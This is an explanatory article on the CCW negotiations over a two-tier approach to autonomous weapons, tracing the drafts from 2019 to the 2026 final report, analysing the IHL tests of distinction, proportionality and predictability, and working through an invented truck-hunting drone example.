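# The CCW two-tier approach: prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law

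## What is the two-tier approach, and where did it come from?

The two-tier approach is a plan for international rules on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without a human operator intervening. States would prohibit those that armed forces cannot use lawfully (the first tier) and regulate the rest (the second tier).

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties fight an armed conflict and protects people who take no part in it. IHL already binds every army that uses an autonomous weapon, so a ban on weapons that cannot comply with it may seem to prohibit only what is already illegal. Much of the debate has been about whether the first tier should add anything to existing law, and if so, what.

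### The CCW and its consensus rule

States have held the discussion mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty from 1981 with 128 parties. The convention's restrictions on particular weapons are in its protocols. Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) points out that Protocol I bans weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect and Protocol IV bans lasers built to blind, while other protocols regulate weapons. There are five protocols so far, so a CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would most naturally be a sixth.

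The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, including one about procedure. In November 2023 they could not confirm their own rules of procedure, according to the CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2023) ("High Contracting Party" is the formal name for a state bound by the convention). After a full day of debate Russia had accepted none of the chair's proposals, and the meeting went ahead informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, a newsletter from a disarmament group that follows the talks. Giving every party a veto tends to produce weak texts. One advantage for people who want rules that bind the big military powers is that China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all take part, and any text the parties adopt is one that none of these states blocked.

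### The rules an autonomous weapon has to meet

Three rules of IHL come up in nearly every text on the subject. An annex to *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which the United States submitted with the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and the Republic of Korea, briefly defines them.

- Distinction: attackers may direct force only at combatants and other military objectives. A gunner may fire on a tank but not on the bus behind it.
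- Proportionality: the civilian harm that an attacker expects to cause incidentally must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying one parked army truck does not justify bringing down the occupied apartment block next to it.
- Precautions in attack: planners and commanders must do what is practicable to spare civilians. If a night strike on a bridge would achieve as much as a strike at rush hour, they should wait for night.

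All of these depend on the circumstances. The same weapon might be lawful against warships on the open sea and unlawful in a harbour full of ferries. The proposals therefore treat a weapon that nobody could ever use lawfully differently from one that somebody might misuse.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The CCW body that works on this is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and for years it had no agreed description of its own subject. From 2024 its Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a series of drafts called the rolling text. The July 2024 version covered, in short, any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed this as close to what campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had in mind. (Article 36 is a British campaign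 group; it takes its name from the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons.)

By December 2025 the description was longer. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It adds that a weapon still fits the description even if an operator has set the target parameters or the weapon can be used without killing anyone. States also kept the right to change the description or exclude certain types of system later.

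The Israeli Harpy fits this definition. It is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area, listens for enemy radar and dives onto an emitter it detects. The crew chooses the area and the kind of signal before launch, but nobody approves the specific radar it attacks. *Laws on LAWS*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, lists it among the weapons with some autonomy that armed forces already have, along with the Phalanx, an American ship-mounted gun. A drone falls outside the definition if its pilot picks out a vehicle on a video feed and fires a missile at it. Even if software keeps the aircraft in the air, a human selects and engages the target.

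The final report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 changed the wording again. The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines the new wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The weapons and components now need only be "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" identification, selection and engagement without a human operator intervening, and of carrying out all three steps in a way that "results in loss of life".

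Sari first questions the Group's removal of "functionally integrated", which he reads as covering only the components a weapon needs in order to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the phrase excluded the station. The Chair told delegates that the new phrase conveys the same meaning, but Sari is not convinced. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the sensor that spots the target and the launcher that fires may change from one engagement to the next, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination is "the weapon". Read literally, a test of capability may also cover any sensor that could supply data to such a combination, and states might then have to give that sensor a legal review as if it were a weapon. Sari writes that it is unclear whether the Group intended this.

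The Chair tried to clarify some of the meaning before the adoption. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said for the record that "capable of" applies to the whole phrase, including the manner of engagement, and that a system's purpose or primary function is irrelevant. The Group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. On this reading, the Phalanx is not excluded merely because its builders meant it to shoot down missiles; what matters is whether it could also kill. The reading also makes the word "lethal" somewhat less important. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) prefer to leave that word out, since whether a weapon kills depends more on how someone uses it than on its design.

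He also distinguished weapons by how much of the target selection people do. If the people planning an attack have themselves picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, the weapon seems to fall outside the description. If they have only named a class of targets, such as tanks, and the system works out which objects to hit, the weapon falls within it. Türkiye put on record at the same meeting that it regards the whole passage as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. States have therefore agreed on the wording but perhaps not on exactly which weapons it covers. This matters because the prohibition can apply only to weapons that fit the description.

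### From expert meetings to two tiers

The subject came to the CCW from human rights bodies. As Blanchard and Goussac recount in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), two UN special rapporteurs on extrajudicial executions raised it in 2010 and 2013, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a single-tier approach, a treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons". Brazil and France suggested informal meetings of experts, which the CCW parties held in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, and it first met in November 2017.

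In 2019 the GGE adopted eleven guiding principles. They affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. They also state that the technology should not be anthropomorphized. The principles left open whether the next step should be a treaty, a political declaration or a clarification of existing obligations.

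The GGE also concluded in its 2019 report, in a passage that Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces, that nobody may use a weapon of this kind if it is inherently indiscriminate, causes superfluous injury or is "otherwise incapable" of lawful use. The core of the first tier therefore had consensus in 2019, though only as a statement about existing law. The 2020 Chair suggested there was consensus that weapons are unlawful if users cannot limit their effects as IHL requires, but the GGE agreed on no substantive conclusions in 2020 or 2021.

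The ICRC, a humanitarian organisation that acts as a guardian of IHL, had meanwhile made the ban more specific. In a May 2021 position paper, it recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. For all others, it wanted human supervision and limits on the types of target, on duration, area and scale, and on the situations of use. The ban on unpredictable weapons stays close to existing IHL, because a user who cannot foresee what a weapon will do can hardly direct it at a military objective. The ban on targeting people goes further. It rests partly on ethics and would cover even a weapon that fired only at enemy soldiers and never made a mistake. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) has the same structure,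 calling for an instrument that prohibits unacceptable systems and restricts others.

The two tiers appeared under that name in 2022. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 3* notes that France and Germany called for states to prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. They then included the idea in *Working paper* (2022), which they sponsored with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden; the GGE's list for that year also names Italy as a sponsor. The sponsors wanted to outlaw lethal systems operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other systems so that their use complies with IHL. Few armies, if any, would want a weapon outside their own chain of command, so the first tier would have required its sponsors to give up very little, and most of the practical limits would have come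 from the second.

By July 2022, the vast majority of participating states supported some version of the two-tier approach, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. But the newsletter describes the approach ambiguously, with some systems "prohibited, or deemed already unlawful under IHL". A state can agree that some systems are already unlawful and still oppose any new prohibition. The GGE on LAWS did not choose an approach. Its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists one that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL" among options ranging from binding treaties to no further legal measures.

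### Three rival texts in 2023

The GGE considered several proposals in 2023. Three of them set out prohibitions followed by regulation, but they differ on nearly everything else.

The draft articles from the United States and its five partners use existing IHL as the standard. Poland joined in a later revision, according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The opening article restates the 2019 conclusion. Under the draft articles, developers must not design a system to target civilians or spread terror among them, or to carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm or for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. They may develop systems only if users can anticipate and control the effects as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances. These provisions are more detailed than a bare restatement, but under Article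 7 the draft articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation", so in legal form they clarify the law without changing it.

Pakistan proposed elements of a binding CCW protocol, rather than a full draft. The protocol would prohibit the development, deployment and use of certain systems. First on Pakistan's list are systems that lack "human control over the decision to use force". The list also includes systems that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or take feasible precautions, and systems whose effects people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain. Pakistan reasons that IHL has humans at its centre, so a weapon whose critical functions escape human control is non-compliant for that reason alone. The United States and its partners measure compliance mainly by what a weapon does to civilians and who answers for it. Pakistan's premise therefore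 leads to a far larger first tier from what sounds like the same test. Pakistan also argued that national weapons reviews are useful but insufficient, because other states cannot verify them.

The third text came from a largely Latin American group. Its 2022 version, Argentina, Ecuador, Costa Rica and eight other states' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), is a complete treaty text with seven articles. Colombia, Palestine and Peru joined for the 2023 paper, bringing the number of sponsors to fourteen. The 2022 ban covers the widest range of activities of the three, from developing and producing a weapon to possessing, transferring and using it. But it applies only if the designers intended a system's autonomous functions for attacks outside "meaningful human control" *and* the system's use does not comply with IHL principles or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the ban would not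 cover a system outside human control that otherwise complied. The next section of the same article mostly closes this gap by requiring each party to ensure meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomy, but this requirement is a regulation rather than part of the ban.

States disagreed over legal form at least as much as over content. The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2023) argued for a treaty by pointing to the CCW's history, saying that states would not have needed a protocol on blinding lasers if general IHL were enough for new technologies.

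### The 2023 report and the new mandate

Little of this made it into the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), which had to be adopted by consensus. A draft dated 6 May would have ruled out deploying or using systems whose effects in attacks users cannot anticipate and control as IHL requires. A military lawyer could apply that test to a particular weapon. The Group finished in the early hours of 20 May, after the meeting had ejected observers at Russia's insistence. The final report's main conclusion was that states must not use autonomous weapons "if they are incapable of being used in compliance with" IHL. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* called this circular, which seems fair to the extent that the sentence gives no criterion for telling which weapons are incapable. The ICRC objected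 that the text reflected ethical concerns too little, and that its scope was unsettled without an agreed understanding of autonomous weapons.

The report did include some material for a second tier. Under it, states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and train operators adequately, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. It also used the structure of a ban followed by controls, which now had consensus support.

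In November 2023 the CCW High Contracting Parties gave the GGE a new mandate, which they had discussed behind closed doors. Under the previous mandate, the group was to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures". Under the new one, it had to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument", preferably before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference. The mandate left the legal form open, so the instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration.

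## Which weapons would be prohibited, and which only regulated?

The rolling text of 18 December 2025 from the GGE on LAWS has five parts, called boxes, and Box III contains both tiers. Agreement on the text was provisional, because "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The final report of September 2026 changed some of the wording.

### Weapons that are unlawful in every use

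Paragraph 1 bars, "in all circumstances", the use of the three kinds of autonomous weapon that the GGE named in 2019.

- Weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. This rule comes from Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on fighting. It is also customary law, meaning a rule that binds states because they generally follow it as law, and it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states, according to Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *General Principles on the Use of Weapons (Rules 70–71)*. It protects soldiers too. An autonomous laser built to blind people would be illegal however well it chose its targets.
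- Inherently indiscriminate weapons, which nobody can aim at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires. The source is Article 51 of the same treaty, along with a customary rule.
- Weapons "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". This is a catch-all with no single source. A drone that releases nerve gas would fall under it, because customary law bans chemical weapons whatever their accuracy.

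Most of the argument about autonomy concerns inherently indiscriminate weapons, which are easy to confuse with indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of its study of customary law, classes an attack as indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, if they use a weapon that they cannot direct at one, or if they use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit. A 2014 ICRC report notes that the first type of attack depends on how people use the weapon, not on which weapon it is. For example, a crew that drops precise bombs on a town without choosing a target has carried out an indiscriminate attack with a lawful weapon.

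The Scud, a ballistic missile too inaccurate to hit a chosen building, is a standard example of a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. The website Crimes of War describes it as impossible to direct at specific military objectives. The ICRC study, citing a US Air Force pamphlet, uses biological weapons as its example of effects that nobody can limit. An attacker could aim one at a barracks but could not control whom the disease then infected. The study acknowledges that a ban on effects that exceed the law's limits "begs the question as to what those limitations are". Drawing on state practice, it interprets the ban as covering effects that cannot be controlled in time and space and are likely to strike soldiers and civilians alike.

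It is less clear how many of a weapon's uses must be unlawful before the weapon itself is unlawful. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. Under a strict reading of that test, a weapon would fail if even one of its expected uses could not comply. Paragraph 1 seems less strict, since a weapon with one realistic lawful use is not "incapable" of compliance. A Scud might pass the test in paragraph 1 because it could lawfully be fired at a huge, isolated desert base, but still fail the ICRC's test.

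### Uses that are unlawful

Paragraph 2 applies to weapons that may be lawful in other circumstances. It bars using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances of use. "Limited" comes from Article 51, which treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. "Anticipated" comes less directly from the proportionality rule in the same article, because an attacker cannot apply that rule without forecasting the attack's effects.

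With most weapons, commanders judge in advance a strike on a target that someone has already chosen. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance every strike the system might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active, and allow for changes they could reasonably foresee. If a commander activates a system at eight in the morning beside a road that refugees are likely to use by noon, the commander must account for the refugees in the legal judgement made at activation. The ICRC dates the attack from activation because that is the last point at which a human can make this judgement, though it acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins.

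In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC singled out this prohibition as one the Group had to keep. Paragraph 1 rarely matters once a weapon is in service, whereas paragraph 2 applies to every plan of attack.

Paragraph 3 prohibits directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects, as Articles 51 and 52 already do. It mainly concerns what the attacker chooses to target. A commander who wants to hit only tanks, but has no idea what else the system will hit, would more likely violate paragraph 2 than paragraph 3.

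### Making, keeping and selling prohibited weapons

Under paragraph 4, states must not manufacture, otherwise acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Articles 35 and 51 deal only with use. Article 36 is the closest to a source for these prohibitions, because it obliges states to check a new weapon's legality while they are studying, developing or acquiring it, but it does not expressly ban owning one.

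The ban in paragraph 4 appears to apply to paragraph 1 but not paragraph 2. If a weapon is unlawful over cities but lawful over open sea, a state may build, store and sell it. The ban also leaves out development, though paragraph 8 partly addresses this by requiring states to take the prohibitions into account in design and development.

An exception would let states retain, acquire and transfer prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. An army could keep a few captured drones to test its jammers on, for example, but only the minimum number necessary, and it would have to destroy them afterwards. It is unclear whether a state could also build new weapons for these purposes, because the phrase "manufacturing, otherwise acquiring" treats manufacture as one way of acquiring a weapon.

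### Limits on all other autonomous weapons

The second tier begins with a general rule in paragraph 5 that armed forces may use autonomous weapons only in accordance with IHL. Paragraph 6 adds that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep their use and effects lawful. The draft does not define this phrase, but paragraph 7 lists measures by which states should ensure it:

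- Command: a responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as regards what the system identifies, selects and engages.
- Scale: those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the system can undertake by itself.
- Changes: the system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
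- Deactivation: people can switch the weapon off in time, or it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself, or both.
- Place and target: the weapon operates inside a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

States "should" ensure these things, and lawyers usually read "should" as a recommendation. But a commander who ignores them may be unable to comply with the prohibition in paragraph 2. For instance, a time limit is optional under paragraph 7, but if the effects of a particular attack cannot be limited without one, using the weapon without one is unlawful. Human Rights Watch objected that the draft requires human control without making clear that a lack of it warrants a prohibition.

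The phrase "military objects" is also imprecise. In its working paper, the ICRC interprets it as covering only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other things become military objectives only through their use, location or purpose. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be back on its normal route by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. In its position paper, the ICRC similarly notes that a system targeting utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers may well strike trucks of the same shape carrying fleeing civilians.

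### An invented example

Suppose an army has a drone system that finds and attacks enemy supply trucks, and tests show that it misidentifies 1% of civilian trucks as military. The expected number of mistaken strikes is then 1% of the number of civilian trucks it encounters.

| Use | Civilian trucks met | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Small desert area | 3 | 0.03 |
| Whole city, one day | 5,000 | 50 |
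| Closed road in the same city, one hour at night | 3 | 0.03 |

In the desert, there is about a 3% chance that the system hits at least one civilian truck. The commander can forecast that and keep the risk small, so the use probably satisfies paragraph 2. Having a realistic lawful use also takes the system out of paragraph 1, which covers only weapons incapable of lawful use. The attack could still break the rule on precautions in paragraph 5. If the army has a reconnaissance drone nearby that could check who is driving the trucks, it should probably use the drone before attacking.

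Over the city, the commander can anticipate about fifty wrong strikes, but nothing in the plan limits them, so paragraph 2 bars the use. In a similar case, the ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against troop carriers where they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes.

Second-tier limits could make an attack in the city lawful, but some would help much more than others. Suppose that ten enemy trucks also drive through the city and the system recognises all of them. It would then make about sixty strikes, fifty of them on civilian trucks. If the army capped the system at six engagements, about five of the six would still hit civilian trucks, because a cap reduces the number of errors but not their share. Limits on place and time work better. The army could close one supply road to civilian traffic, send the system there for an hour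 at night and have an operator ready to call it off. If only three civilian trucks strayed onto the road, the expected number of mistaken strikes would be the same as in the desert. The army could also restrict the system to tanks, though it may still mistake a large construction vehicle for a tank.

A legal maximum error rate would allow very different numbers of wrong strikes, since the same 1% produced 0.03 in one place and 50 in another. Even the expected number of errors would not determine whether an attack is lawful, because proportionality also depends on what the attack would achieve, and precautions depend on what else the attacker could have done. Article 52 requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use, but it does not express doubt as a percentage. The ICRC writes that the definitions of combatants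 and military objectives "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

Nathan G. Wood also rejects a fixed threshold, but he is more permissive. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), he imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers, but it would probably also kill three to five of the civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles. Wood argues that the attacker would be directing either weapon at the command centre, so the civilian deaths would be incidental harm in both cases. He concludes that the attacker would be obliged to use the drone because it would kill fewer civilians.

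This is a strong argument against treating every expected misidentification as illegal, but a weaker one for sending the truck hunter over a whole city. Wood's drone is confined to one building that is itself a military objective, while the truck hunter has no specific objective until its software finds something that looks like one.

Now suppose the system keeps learning in the field. The 1% error rate was correct on the day of the test, but after six hours of retraining itself the system might misidentify 0.2% of civilian trucks or 20%, and nobody knows which. In the desert, the commander can still cap the damage, because there are only three civilian trucks to hit, but can no longer forecast what the system will strike. The system therefore fails the "anticipated" requirement while still meeting the "limited" one, and paragraph 2 requires both.

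The ICRC goes further, concluding that such a weapon would likely be indiscriminate by nature and so fall under paragraph 1. It compares using one to "blind firing". Wood replies that no system is completely unpredictable, and that a system need only be predictable enough for a particular mission. His view seems more convincing for a stretch of sea with no civilian ships, where even a very high error rate would harm no civilians. Paragraph 2 gives him some support, since it requires only as much anticipation as IHL does in the circumstances.

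Under paragraph 7, the army should prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters. The obvious way to do this is to freeze the software before launch. But the draft does not say whether "mission parameters" include how the software recognizes a truck. If the term covers only the orders (strike trucks, in this area, until six o'clock), the error rate could rise while the orders stay the same.

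### Does any real weapon fall under paragraph 1?

Few autonomous weapons in service, and possibly none, would fall under the prohibition. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use today's systems against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. A weapon with a record of such uses can clearly be used lawfully. The designs the ICRC suggests prohibiting are systems whose machine learning changes their behaviour after activation and some swarms whose members interact in unforeseeable ways.

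Landmines are the most useful precedent. The ICRC regards mines that a victim sets off as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since they detect a person or vehicle and explode without anyone deciding that they should. Although mines harmed civilians, states did not consider the general ban on indiscriminate weapons enough to deal with them. They restricted mines in CCW protocols in 1980 and 1996, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. Anti-vehicle mines are still lawful. If the general ban was not enough to outlaw landmines, it probably will not outlaw many drones, and most of the practical limits would come from paragraph 2.

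### How a weapons review would decide

In practice, government lawyers reviewing new weapons would apply paragraph 1. Under Article 36, they must determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". A weapon prohibited in all circumstances belongs in the first tier, while one prohibited only in some can be approved with conditions. Box IV of the rolling text recommends the same review, and another after any change that significantly affects the system's expected effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. It also recommends testing, including realistic simulations of operations.

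Reviewers of the hypothetical truck-hunting weapon would first check whether its warhead is banned by treaty or causes superfluous injury. They would then consider whether soldiers could direct the system at military objectives in its expected uses. If its error rate were a stable 1%, they might approve it for open country, forbid its use over cities and require the army to lock the software. The version that learns in the field would be much harder to approve. The ICRC holds that reviewers must be able to understand and predict a system, and that states must review it again if learning changes how it selects or engages targets, which could mean a new review every hour if the system changes that often.

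The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy, although it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. In a reply to a SIPRI questionnaire, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) said it has no single review body. An authorised attorney must review each weapon the department intends to acquire, and the Army, Navy and Air Force generally assign this to their own senior military lawyers. The Air Force's general counsel handles its most secret programmes. The lawyers support the acquisition process but do not lead it. During the First World War, Army lawyers had already reviewed new armour-piercing ammunition and judged it lawful. The department has since replaced its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons with one dated January 2023.

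This kind of review cannot settle whether a later attack is lawful, because the reviewers do not know where the commander will use the weapon or what will be nearby. States could also reach different conclusions about the same system because they disagree about which limits IHL already imposes. Box IV only encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

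## How did the prohibition change between 2024 and 2026?

The first-tier prohibition became narrower. The Chair's draft of July 2024 would have prohibited the weapons themselves, along with any system operating without appropriate human control. The final report of September 2026 appears to prohibit only their use. In between, the Chair added a ban on manufacture and later withdrew it. A requirement that the weapons be predictable was also added and removed twice.

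| Version | What it prohibited | Effects that made a use unlawful | Predictability requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | Weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and systems without appropriate human control | Not "anticipated and controlled" | Yes, for a weapon's effects |
| 18 December 2025 | Use, manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer | Not "anticipated and limited" | No |
| 7 July 2026 (draft report) | Use, manufacture and related activities | Not "anticipated and limited" | Yes, for how a weapon functions |
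| 3 September 2026 (revised draft) | Use | No change announced | Yes, with a clarification |
| Final report | Use | No change reported | No |

### From July 2024 to December 2025

Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* reproduces the full July 2024 draft. The draft's broadest sentence prohibited autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL". The sentence did not specify an activity, so a lawyer could read it as covering development and possession as well as use.

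Another sentence prohibited systems that "operate without appropriate control or human judgement". This made a lack of human control illegal in itself, much as Pakistan had proposed in 2023.

The draft also barred deploying or using a weapon if its effects in attacks could not be "anticipated and controlled" as IHL requires. The group Article 36 traced this test to the draft articles from the United States and its partners, and welcomed it as a reason to limit the duration, area and scale of attacks. The draft then listed those limits among the things states "must" do. Article 36 expected delegations to weaken the text during that session and doubted that they would agree on it at all.

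The Chair issued new versions of the draft on 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. A separate revision of Box III, which contains both tiers, came out on 6 March 2025. By 18 December 2025, the blanket ban on non-compliant weapons had become a ban on using them, with a separate paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring them. That paragraph was at least more explicit than anything in the July 2024 draft.

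The December draft from the GGE on LAWS no longer banned systems without human control. It addressed human control only in the second tier, where the measures for ensuring it were recommendations.

The Chair had also replaced "controlled" with "limited" in the test for effects, which probably made the test easier to satisfy. For example, a crew that cannot contact a drone after launch can still limit its effects beforehand by choosing an empty area and loading little fuel, but it could hardly claim to control them once the drone is in the air. "Anticipated and controlled" remained in paragraph 7, but only as a recommendation.

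### The predictability requirement

The July 2024 draft required the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", but the December 2025 draft omitted this requirement. The draft final report of 7 July 2026 includes it again, as paragraph 39(c). The substantive part of that report came from a rolling text that the Chair circulated on 5 June, as he explained in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript.

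The prohibition changed in one respect. The 2024 clause applied to a weapon's effects, whereas the ICRC describes paragraph 39(c) as covering the weapon's operation and functioning. Functioning is easier to test because engineers can measure a system's error rate on a test range.

Roughly speaking, the invented truck-hunting drone would be predictable if the army knew before launch what the drone would and would not attack, and reliable if it behaved that way every time, including in rain and dust. It would be traceable if investigators could later reconstruct what the sensors recorded and what the software did with the data. It would be explainable if someone could work out why the software classed a particular vehicle as military.

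The ICRC wanted states to keep this clause because it was connected to paragraph 32 of the July draft, which banned using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. It wrote that the two provisions together implement the IHL rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Paragraph 32 applies to a particular use, and a commander can obey it only if the weapon behaves consistently enough to predict. Paragraph 39(c) would have made states address predictability earlier, while designing and testing the weapon. Article 36 had similarly written in 2024 that users need these characteristics to understand the systems they deploy.

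Deleting the extra clause changes the law less than it may seem, because a weapon so unpredictable that nobody could anticipate its effects would still violate paragraph 32. But without the clause, a government that buys a system its own engineers cannot explain could more easily argue that its commanders anticipate the effects well enough, and outsiders would have no agreed list of properties to check.

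Mexico welcomed the clause in the final session on 2 September, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). The next day the Chair presented a revised draft and said that paragraph 39, almost certainly the predictability requirement, contained terms that some delegations did not regard as agreed under IHL or as having a shared interpretation. He kept the paragraph because it was very important to many delegations, and added an explanation of what the terms meant in this context.

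### The ban on manufacture

In the same revision, the Chair removed the paragraph on manufacture (paragraph 34 of the July draft). According to the United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He added that future negotiations on an instrument might return to the subject.

The deletion significantly weakened the first tier, because the ban on making and keeping the weapons was one of the few parts that clearly went beyond Additional Protocol I. Without that ban, a state could build and stockpile a weapon that it could never lawfully use. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not make restoring the ban a condition of their support. Armenia would have liked the text to address the risks of autonomous weapons being transferred or diverted to other users.

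Most of the delegations that spoke before lunch on 3 September seemed close to accepting the revised draft. The Republic of Korea, Canada and France were generally ready to accept it as it stood. Switzerland called it a minimum and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. The United States thought the draft addressed the two-tier structure well and described the remaining work of making sure the text stated the law accurately as "really a technical exercise". Russia called the draft a step in the right direction that needed fine-tuning.

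### The last night

According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair suspended the formal session on Friday 4 September, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked the parties to reconvene in another room at 7.30 that evening. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic convention that lets a meeting run past its deadline. This probably explains why the official adoption date is 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

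The Washington Post later reconstructed the day from documents and accounts from three people familiar with the closed discussions. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises the Post's report, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN did not respond to the Post's requests for comment.

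The Post reported that the two delegations removed the requirement for weapons to operate in a predictable and reliable way. Human Rights Watch adds that explainability and traceability were also removed, which left nothing of the clause the Chair had tried to save the day before. Both accounts say that ethical considerations were removed as well. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also has no references to design and development, and it uses IHL as its standard where earlier versions used international law as a whole. The narrower standard matters mainly because it leaves out human rights law, which may also apply during a war.

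According to the Post, the negotiators also deleted a provision that would have required humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The provision was probably weaker than a requirement to approve every target, which would have ruled out autonomous weapons altogether. The December 2025 draft had recommended a legal assessment by a human, which a commander could make before activating the weapon.

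Some measures on weapons that change after approval also disappeared. At a preparatory meeting the following week, France said the report omitted several subjects, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States said the Group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the Friday evening, so delegations may have cut the limits only in the last few hours. The December draft had contained recommendations on both the reviews and the limits, which were the parts of the second tier that applied most directly to a truck hunter that retrains itself in the field.

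### What the final report kept

The parties adopted the report by consensus, and UNODA lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September, when the text was not yet public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The first tier survived as a restriction on weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, France says that the report contains clear prohibitions and confirms the division between prohibition and regulation. But the wording had changed since December 2025, when the main rules began "It is prohibited". On the last evening, Türkiye counted paragraphs 31 and 32 among those worded with "must", which suggests that they now set out what states must not do.

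Neither Human Rights Watch nor IANS reports any change to the test of anticipated and limited effects. But the delegations kept editing for hours after Türkiye spoke, so the December and July drafts may not match the exact wording they adopted.

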